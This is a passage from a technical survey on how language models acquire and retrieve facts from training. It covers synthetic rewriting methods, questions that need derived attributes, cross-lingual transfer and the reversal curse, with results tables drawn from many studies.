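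Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, uses a second language model to write new training text. This model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes passages about how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the original documents. After training on them, Llama answered 56.2% of the questions correctly. The original Llama answered 60.4% correctly when relevant passages were retrieved and added to its prompt. Training on paraphrases of the documents helped less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

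EntiGraph adds no outside information, so Yang and colleagues argue that it "rearranges" what the documents contain. Their mathematical model treats a document as a set of stated links between entities. If the text links A to B and B to C, a passage about A and C can state a link that the document only implies. After $t$ such passages the share of links that the model knows is roughly

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

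Here $p$ is the share of links stated in the original, and $C$ depends on how many more follow from chains of stated links. The sum is the fraction of these implied links still missing, where $\mu(k)$ is the share of links of type $k$ and $a_k$ is the rate at which new passages supply them. Accuracy rises quickly, then levels off, and the formula fits the measured curve well. But on this account the second model works out the implied links and Llama memorizes the results, so the gain would come from storing new statements rather than from better retrieval of the old ones. The test also allowed Llama to reason before choosing among four options, so it did not measure recall directly.

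In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used a harder test of recall, with 3,449 short questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia and no answer options. In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a given document, such as putting its events on a timeline, inventing quiz questions or linking it to related topics, and then writes a new text using each one. Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods by training Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps with each method. The methods that generate text produced about 4 billion words each.

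| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

A model trained with Active Reading did about as well from memory as the untrained model did with the relevant article in its prompt (65.9%). The highest-scoring version was given a hint about the kind of test to expect, but a version without it still scored 63.3%.

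These results came from training on only the articles that the questions were about. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many articles, accuracy dropped substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and by mixing in more of the ordinary pretraining text. They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model correctly answered 23.5% of SimpleQA, the larger set from which they had drawn their questions, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama and 17.1% for Llama's 405-billion-parameter version. On more typical trivia questions, the gain was only 2 to 4 points.

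Simpler rewriting can do as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's own study strategies with seven fixed instructions, such as explaining the text like a teacher or writing a discussion between two readers. On questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, with 120 million training tokens for each method, SPA scored 91.3%, Active Reading 90.3% and plain rephrasing 86.9%. Rephrasing did far worse than Active Reading in Lin and colleagues' test but came close to it here, so the advantage of elaborate rewriting depends heavily on the test and on how much text the generator produces. On the articles and books used for EntiGraph, SPA scored 57.0%, slightly above EntiGraph's 56.2%, with text from a cheaper generator.

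All these methods can also teach errors, because a model trained on the resulting text learns any mistakes in it along with the facts. *It's All Training* (2026) points out that EntiGraph can introduce claims absent from the source and that Active Reading has no explicit step for checking facts.

Yandex, a Russian technology company, tested augmentation for its own language models in short training runs on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a benchmark (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). Repeating the original pages gave a benchmark score of 59.5%. Replacing them with rewrites added 2.3 points, combining originals and rewrites added 4.6, and combining originals, rewrites and questions added 6.9. Training on questions and answers alone added almost nothing.

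The expected gains did not appear in longer runs on a much larger body of text. Yandex's researchers concluded that each useful fact had become too rare in the mixture, and found that more passes through the data did not solve the problem. They then extended the rewriting to about 30% of their factual web documents. A long run with this and other data improvements gained about 5 points on a test of factual questions.

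### Better retrieval or more exposure

Rewriting might help only because it states a fact more often, if the fact was too rare in the original training text. The biography experiments rule this out in their setting, because the number of training steps was the same and the celebrities' biographies improved extraction for people whose own biographies had not changed. With real documents, a fair comparison must match at least the amount of training text, as Lin and colleagues did. Even then, one method might state the tested facts more often than another. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and found that synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, although training on them led to a much lower score. *AFCS* (2026) warns that, with its own method of generating text, a fact's presence in the training text does not guarantee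 that the model stores or retrieves it.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They collected 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended, and had another model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum answers. In one experiment, they resumed pretraining the open model OLMo-2 7B from a late checkpoint with its original settings. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents.

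| Text about the documents | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Log probability of the exact missing words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and new genres | 40.3% | −9.56 |
| New genres only | 42.3% | −11.99 |

The texts in new genres contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so extra exposure to those phrases cannot explain the gains, which were modest. Training only on the new genres gave the best recognition, but repetition worked better for completing sentences close to the original wording.

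Lee and colleagues also explain why researchers had disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps. They point to the size of the batch, the set of texts used in each training step to adjust the weights. With small batches, repeating one document soon made the model overfit, or learn the exact wording at the expense of everything else, and paraphrases delayed this. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which has a similar effect, and with these, paraphrases added little or even hurt. Allen-Zhu and Li found a large benefit using batches of 96 sequences, while in 2024 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrasing made models learn facts less well. Part of the apparent improvement in retrieval may therefore come from reduced overfitting.

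Varied text can also protect facts from later training. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 invented facts one after another. After the last fact, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier ones when trained on repeated statements, and 36.8% when trained on varied examples.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates retrieval from exposure by giving two copies of a model identical training on a set of facts and varying only what they learned before. The model was Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model, and the facts were the capitals of fictional countries. One copy first learned 1,000 capitals only from statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other learned the same capitals from statements, questions, dialogues, commands and short entries such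 as "Capital of A: B". Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from the same statements, and both could complete those statements more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy that had learned only from statements gave the right capital 0.0% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the other.

Exposure to the new capitals cannot explain that difference. The earlier facts did not have to be right, either. When the first stage paired countries with the wrong capitals, in short entries only, the model still answered 64% of the list prompts about the new capitals. Patching also showed that the copy trained only on statements had stored the facts. Jang and colleagues took the hidden state just before the answer in a statement and put it into the failing list prompt, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. A state from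 a statement about a different country worked almost as well, so the patch was not supplying the answer.

This differs from the failure in the fixed-order biographies. Pythia had linked the country to its capital, but the list prompt didn't retrieve the link. Allen-Zhu and Li's model seems to have had no usable link from Anya's name to her employer, only one from the rest of her biography. Augmentation changed what their model stored, while varied prompts changed how Pythia retrieved what it had already stored. Even after the varied training, Pythia still failed on more than 80% of possessive prompts ("X's capital is"). Another pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 60% of the list prompts without any such training, so models that can already handle many phrasings may gain less from it.

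A related effect appears with longer documents. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewritten stories and added questions and answers about unrelated medical records. The model did better on questions about the stories than when trained on the same amount of story text alone. The medical questions could not have taught it anything about the plots, so they must have improved its use of what it had learned. Some of the gain, though, may come from practice at explaining an answer. Questions about the stories helped more, which suggests those questions also taught facts.

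Repeating a fact in a single form can also be useful. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts in the form "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token that stands for "mother" in every such pair. After 20 passes, the model answered 36% of ordinary prompts correctly, averaged over five kinds of relation. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the 100 facts in each relation, using a single ordinary wording, and accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76%. More repetition beforehand made the fine-tuning more effective. For facts about books and their authors, accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning was 35% when the model had first gone through the facts three times and 98% when it had done so 20 times.

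That looks like the opposite of what Allen-Zhu and Li found, but in these training lines only the name and the token [X] come before the answer, so the model had no birth date or university to link Cody Ross to instead of Gene Finley. Position is probably not the whole explanation, since birth dates also came straight after the name in the fixed-order biographies, and the model trained on those answered only 33% of birth-date questions. Qwen had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text before it learned these facts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model had been trained only on biographies.

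## Asking for part of a fact, or for a judgement based on it

A model whose training text included five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person could correctly answer nearly every question that asked for a whole attribute, such as Anya Briar Forger's birth date or employer. In a companion paper, *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started from similar models and asked for part of an attribute, such as Anya's birth year, or for a judgement based on one, such as whether she was born in an even month. The models did surprisingly poorly on both kinds of question, even though they could state the full birth date and the judgement took only one easy step from there.

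### Part of an attribute, or two at once

As before, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. They give these rounded results in their conference slides.

| Question about a person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full birth date | 100% |
| Birth year only | 20% |
| Employer, then the city where the employer is based | 98% |
| The employer's city, then the employer | 5% |

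Every biography writes the date as month, day, year, so training required the model to predict "1996" after "October 2,", never straight after Anya's name. Shuffling the sentences doesn't help, because it moves the date as a unit. The main model reads and writes a year as a single token, so the length of the answer isn't the problem either. The model does have some link from the name to the year, because it does better than the 0.5% accuracy expected from guessing among the 200 possible years. The day of the month was easier, since only the month comes before it, and a model trained on shuffled biographies gave it correctly for 82.3% of people. As one remedy, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest training models to predict several tokens ahead, so that they have to predict the year before reading the month and day.

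The model failed on employers and cities when it was trained on biographies that repeated the person's full name in every sentence but kept the sentences in a fixed order. The employer always came before its city, and the employer determines the city. The model could therefore learn that Meta Platforms is in Menlo Park without linking Menlo Park to Anya. If it names the employer first, it can use the company's name in its own answer to produce the city. To name the city first, it has to find the employer without writing it down, much as in a two-hop question. When the sentences were shuffled, the city sometimes came first in the training text, and the model answered in either order almost perfectly.

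### Even months and lucky majors

To test questions that require a judgement, Allen-Zhu and Li used a model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. It could state nearly 100% of birth dates and 98% of majors for people it had seen no questions about. They fine-tuned it to answer questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" for 2,500 to 50,000 people, then tested it on 50,000 others.

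One version of the model was trained only on immediate answers ("Yes"). A second version was trained on a mixture in which half of the answers gave the month first ("October. Yes."). At test time, a special token indicated which kind of answer the second version should give.

| People in the fine-tuning questions | Immediate answer, trained on immediate answers only | Immediate answer, trained on both kinds | Month written first, trained on both kinds |
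|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 | 67.3% | 72.7% | 87.3% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| 25,000 | 86.4% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The slides round the accuracy of the immediate answers down to 50%, the same as guessing, but the table shows that the model does learn the task, though very slowly. Twelve examples, one for each month, could in principle be enough if the model looked up the month and then applied what it had learned about that month. But it can also fit the training answers by linking each name directly to "yes" or "no", which doesn't help it answer questions about anyone else.

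Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that training a model on answers that first write out the relevant attribute does not improve the answers it gives immediately. However, it did improve them by two to five points when the question was whether a person's birth month was even. On other tasks it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the effect was usually small compared with the benefit of writing the attribute down at test time. First teaching the model to answer direct questions about birth dates and majors also made little difference to most tasks.

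Comparisons were harder. The paper's motivating example is whether Anya's university ranks higher than that of Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, another invented person. The researchers tested majors instead, giving each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Anya's major, communications, scores 28 and Sabrina's, music, scores 99. These are the results after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

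| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer, trained on immediate answers only | Attribute written first, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was A born in a later month of the year than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is A's birth month minus B's? | 8.3% | 67.2% | 95.4% |
| What is the score of A's major, modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
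| How much luckier is A's major than B's? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

"Modulo 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5, so the answer for communications is 3.

To see whether scale would help, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated some of these tests with a model more than five times as large. They pretrained it on biographies of 5 million people, written in a very large number of wordings and orders, and fine-tuned it on 2.5 million of those people. When asked which of two majors was luckier, the model was right 69.7% of the time if it answered immediately and 94.4% if it wrote the majors first. When asked how much luckier one major was than the other, it was right 1.2% of the time if it answered immediately and 78.9% if it wrote the majors first. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the immediate results as barely better than guessing, which fits the 1.2% but is too harsh for the 69.7%.

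### What writing the month down changes

Suppose the model must answer the question about Anya's birth month with its next token. As the prompt passes through the layers, the model has to get from her name to October, and then from October to "even". The model learned the first step in pretraining, as a way of producing the word "October" in a sentence about her birth. To answer the question, October has to appear in the hidden states early enough, and in a suitable form, for later layers to work out whether it is an even month.

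If the model writes "October" first, it can do the two steps separately. The first is a kind of lookup it already does well. For the second, it only has to classify a month that is already in the text.

The accuracy figures fit this account. Let $h$ be the share of people for whom the model writes the correct month. If it always classifies a correct month correctly and is right half the time otherwise, its accuracy should be

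$$h + \frac{1-h}{2}.$$

After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month for 91.0%, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 95.5%. The measured accuracy was 94.2%, so failed lookups account for most of the errors. When the same model answered immediately, its accuracy was 80.3%. The formula gives that accuracy if the model used the correct month for about 61% of people and guessed for the rest, even though it could write the correct month for 91%.

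Allen-Zhu and Li also tried having the model write "dot dot dot dot" before its answer. This gave the network extra rounds of computation but did not noticeably improve accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from having the month itself in the text rather than from the extra tokens.

However, the model can learn some second steps without writing anything. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, it gave the exact luckiness score of a person's major with 91.7% accuracy, although this also requires getting from the name to the major and from the major to a number. Accuracy fell to 33.4% for the score modulo 20 and 31.6% for the score modulo 5, even though these have fewer possible answers. Allen-Zhu and Li regard the exact score as a rephrasing of the stored fact, since each major has its own number and the model only has to learn a new name for it. Twenty unrelated majors share each answer modulo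 5, so the training answer "3" gives the model little indication of which major to look up. This may be why it learned so slowly.

Allen-Zhu and Li contrast the question about Anya with one about arithmetic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could tell whether the sum of two numbers from 1 to 12 was even without writing the sum. The task also takes more than one step, but both numbers are in the prompt, so the model need not retrieve anything from its weights. There are only 144 such pairs, though, so GPT-4 might have memorized the answers. It was also far larger than the models trained on biographies, so a fair comparison has to use GPT-4 for the birth months as well.

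### GPT-4 and later models

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on the birth dates of 4,779 real people from Wikipedia, all of whose dates GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had given correctly. GPT-4 gave 99% of these dates correctly. But when they asked it to answer immediately, yes or no, whether each person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time.

GPT-4 did better when asked which of two people was born earlier, with 81.6% accuracy over all pairs. Accuracy fell to 71.1% for people born between 1900 and 1950, and to 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that accuracy depends on how many relevant examples the training data contained. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 was using a rough estimate of when each person lived, which would be enough to put an eighteenth-century composer before a modern footballer, but not to order two people born in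 the same decade.

In October 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on individual questions of these kinds. The 2025 version of the paper adds that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed on the same questions, but gives no accuracies. All of these models are now old.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested comparisons more thoroughly on ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked which of two rivers is longer, which of two stadiums holds more people, and similar questions about ten kinds of entity. They also asked each model for the numbers themselves. If a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km but answers that the Rhine is longer, it contradicts its own figures.

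The models did this often. On average, ranking the two entities by the model's numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to compare them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared entities less accurately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors. The method somewhat favors the numbers, because the researchers asked for each number in three ways and kept the answer in which the model was most confident, but scored the comparisons over twelve prompts.

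The order of the names is more direct evidence that the models were not simply comparing stored numbers, since swapping two rivers in the question doesn't change their lengths. Lehmann and colleagues selected a balanced set of questions in which order, popularity and other cues varied independently. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. Qwen3-1.7B's ratio for order was almost 2, so it was right nearly twice as often when the larger entity was in the position it chose more often. Order was the strongest surface cue in every model. The models also tended to choose the more famous entity, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25.

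A simple statistical formula based only on such cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did. The larger models chose in line with their estimates more often, especially when the two values were far apart or the estimates were accurate. The weakness therefore persisted in open models in late 2025 but was smaller in larger models. Neither this study nor Allen-Zhu and Li's tested the frontier models of 2026, which are far more capable.

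Thinking helped less than it had with the invented biographies. It raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their answers matched the numbers they gave when asked directly more often, by about the same amount, but many contradictions remained. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that a model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In other cases it wrote different numbers from those it had given when asked directly, or skipped the reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li had fine-tuned their models to write the attribute that the question depended on before answering. The Qwen3 models had general training in reasoning, but nothing required them to look up both values before choosing.

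## Changing the wording or language of the question

Early language models often gave the right answer to one wording of a question but not to another that asked for the same fact. Recent models handle most clear rewordings, but changing the language still causes many failures, especially when the two languages use different scripts.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests and paraphrases

One of the first tests of factual knowledge in language models was LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns each fact into a statement with a missing word, such as "Chopin was born in ___". The model ranks the words in a fixed vocabulary by how likely they are to fill the blank, and scores well if the right word is near the top. The facts come from four sources, which supply three biographical relations, 41 relations from Wikidata, 16 commonsense relations and 305 reworded quiz questions,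 according to *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019).

A model that fails on "X was born in Y" might succeed with another sentence about birthplaces, so *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound on what the model knows. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) measured the effect of wording by searching for better prompts, some mined from text and others made by paraphrasing an existing prompt. The best single prompts raised the accuracy of BERT-base, an early Google model, from 31.1% to 34.1%. Poor wording had therefore kept the model from retrieving some of what it knew, but most of the errors remained with better prompts.

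Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer however the question is worded. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations. Consistency was poor in every model they tried, though it varied a lot between relations. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), the test even made consistency easier by letting models choose only from a restricted list of answers.

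Average accuracy now depends much less on wording. WikiProfile found no detectable effect of phrasing in 13 models from 2025. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points between five wordings, even in models with only 572 million parameters. But an unfamiliar format can still stop a small model from retrieving a fact, as when Pythia failed on list items.

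### Testing transfer between languages

A model may answer a question correctly in both German and Korean because it learned the fact separately in each language. To test whether it can learn a fact in one language and retrieve it in another, researchers need facts that appear in its training data in only one language. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias. One such fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. The dataset has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

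The benchmark has two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language being tested. The transfer score counts only questions that the model got right in the source language:

$$\text{transfer} = P(\text{correct in the tested language} \mid \text{correct in the source language}).$$

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language, shown in the second column below.

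| Model | Correct in source language | Transfer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The overall score kept rising, mostly because the larger models could answer more questions in the source language.

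Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages made almost no difference. Naming the source language raised its overall score from 34.5% to 41.4%, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the original text, still in the source language, the model scored 94.3%. It had little trouble using a text in one language to answer a question in another, so the difficulty was retrieving the fact from its weights.

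Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they translated each question and its options into a random mixture of five languages, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. Some of that drop may be unrelated to retrieval, because the models tended to avoid an option in a foreign language when the others were in English. When that option was wrong, they did better than on the all-English test.

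In a second experiment, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned open models on English questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The models then answered questions about the same facts better in English than in French, German, Spanish or Italian. The score measured overlap with the English answer, which would penalize a correct reply in French, but the models tended to reply in English.

More recent models have the same weakness. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five open models that reason before answering, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. After controlling for each model's reading ability in each language, they found that a shared script between the question and the source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on a second benchmark. Once they accounted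 for script, it made no significant difference whether the languages were related, or even the same.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's results fit this pattern. It transferred 100% of the facts it knew in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. There were only 16 German questions. Also, rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so some translated questions may have been less clear.

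### Facts learned once and facts learned twice

ECLeKTic uses Wikipedia as a guide to which facts appeared in a model's training text in each language. But a Korean website may mention Meister even if the Korean Wikipedia has no article about him. Oji and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the second language's training text. They started with an English model and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing material about 500 test facts from some versions of the text. The model then chose among five answers to each question. The wrong answers were close alternatives, such as other cities in the same region.

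| Persian training text | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian, for facts it got right in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| No sentences mentioning the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| No sentences mentioning both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Full text | 46.6% | 59.7% |

When the Persian text never mentioned the subjects, the model transferred about 40% of its English facts to Persian. Judging by the last row alone, the figure would be about 60%, but much of that apparent transfer was separate learning. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower the figure in this way. The third row shows why every mention of the subjects had to be removed: even when no sentence gave the fact outright, the model probably picked it up from neighboring sentences.

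Some facts did transfer from English to Persian. The model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects was 15.5 points more accurate in Persian on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong. For the model with no Persian training, the difference was only 3.4 points. Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Accuracy was little better than the untrained baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. The experiment used a small model and two languages with different scripts, so transfer may be better in larger models or between more similar languages.

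Ordinary pretraining also seems to involve both routes. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B during training and found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, whatever the language. The model could still recall some rare non-English facts, mostly through transfer from English.

A model may even store a single fact partly in a form shared across languages and partly in forms specific to each. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that removing a part of a model's weights common to several languages made it forget facts in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Persian may be unable to reach the fact from the Persian question, or it may have learned a separate Persian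 version too weakly. More Persian text about the fact would help in either case, but only the first is a failure of transfer.

### Where retrieval fails

To answer a Chinese question with a fact learned in English, a model has to recognize the subject's Chinese name, retrieve the fact and produce the answer in Chinese. Researchers have found evidence that models can fail at each step. Much of this evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which word the model would predict at that point.

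Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked LLaMA2-7B for the capital of Canada in Chinese. The logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. Hidden states for the same question in 12 languages became similar in the middle layers and diverged again near the end. When the model got a fact wrong, the right answer often rose through the middle layers as usual, but a wrong one overtook it in the last few. The shared representation is not always mainly English, since the middle layers of BLOOM-560M contained a mixture of languages.

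Wang and colleagues also tried skipping the layers where the answer was lost. Using examples that the model had answered correctly, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state at a late layer $n$ to the one at the final layer $N$:

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b.$$

Replacing the last layers with this map raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that the earlier hidden states contained usable information that the normal final layers did not turn into the right answer.

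*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that such losses explained only a minority of errors in Llama 3.2 3B. In 21.7% of wrong answers, the correct English word was the top prediction at around layer 21, but the model failed to translate it. In the other 78.3%, the correct English word was never the top prediction. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who looked at facts that the model could give in English. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, so the 78.3% probably includes some errors on facts that the model could not recall in any language.

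The conversion failures were not simply due to poor translation. Asked directly to translate the answers, the model got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when it had to recall them. Patching suggested that both tasks relied on MLPs in layers 22–27, but the activity within those layers differed. Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for translation prompts and for factual prompts at layer 21, and added the difference to the hidden state of each factual question:

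$$h'_{21} = h_{21} + (\bar h_{\text{translation}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}).$$

When the model had found the right English answer, the share it converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. A second vector, added at layer 3, helped the model find the English answer. Lu and colleagues made it by averaging hidden states from prompts that contained five example questions. With both vectors, accuracy rose by an average of 19 points across languages. Fine-tuning and including five examples in the prompt each worked better than the vectors.

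Other experiments suggest that the subject's name affects recall. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recalled facts more accurately when the question gave the subject's name in a language the model handled well, either in place of the original name or alongside it. With this change, the correct answer also ranked higher under the logit lens in several languages. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B could not recall facts it had memorized in English when the question was in another language and the names had different forms.

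Bandarkar and colleagues tested how much names matter in larger models by starting the model's thinking with the key name in the source language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. Qwen3-235B's accuracy across scripts rose from 26.1% to 28.6%, while its same-script accuracy stayed at 32.7%. Unrecognized names therefore accounted for a little over a third of the gap between its same-script and cross-script accuracy.

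### Training and prompting remedies

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on general Wikipedia text in which each sentence appeared in a randomly chosen language. With five examples in the prompt, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the mixed-language MMLU from 51.0% to 54.5%. The text was not chosen to teach the tested facts, so the gain probably came from practice at switching languages. Bandarkar and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to consider which original name a transliterated one might stand for. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic only slightly, from 18.1% to 18.9%.

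Larger gains came from asking a model to answer in another language first and then translate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one example, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied law. It named the University of Buenos Aires when working through English. When it could choose the language, it picked Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. These results are for the ECLeKTic benchmark.

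| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% |
| Answering through English | 47.6% |
| Answering through the source language | 51.0% |
| Answering through a language the model chose after considering the fact's origin | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language, combined | 50.6% |
| Thirteen attempts through chosen languages, combined | 59.3% |

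The last two rows are relevant to another explanation for the gap between languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that a key cause is that a model's answers vary more from one attempt to the next outside the source language. On this account, the model can often retrieve the fact, but not reliably. They found that combining several answers raised transfer by up to 12 points. Diskind and colleagues' results suggest that variation is only part of the explanation, since 13 combined attempts in the question's language did slightly worse than one attempt through a well-chosen language.

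Changing languages can also help a model retrieve facts that probably appeared in its training data in the language of the question. Diskind and colleagues tested facts that Wikipedia covers in every language they asked about. Accuracy rose from 54.6% when the model answered directly to 70.4% when it chose a language after considering the fact's origin.

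## Evidence that facts are learned in one direction

In September 2023, two teams independently reported that models trained on a fact in one order fail when asked for it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, and the models got almost none of the reverse questions right. Similar tests on models from 2025 and 2026 have given much the same result. The effect is harder to measure for real people, because the person usually named first in a text also tends to be the one people write about more.

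### Invented people described in one order

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions for this experiment, and Berglund and colleagues paired them at random. Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time", for example, and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The facts were split into three groups of 30. The name always came before the description in the first group and after it in the second. The third group used both orders, to give the models examples of facts that can be reversed. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used, which made 3,600 short training documents.

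The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on all three groups and tested it on the first two with prompts it had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results.

| Order in the training text | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name. On reverse questions, the model scored below the 3.3% expected from picking at random among the 30 names in a group, probably because it had learned to follow a description with a name from the other group.

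A model can get every question wrong and still have a weak link to the right answer, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. They gave the models descriptions from the name-first group and compared

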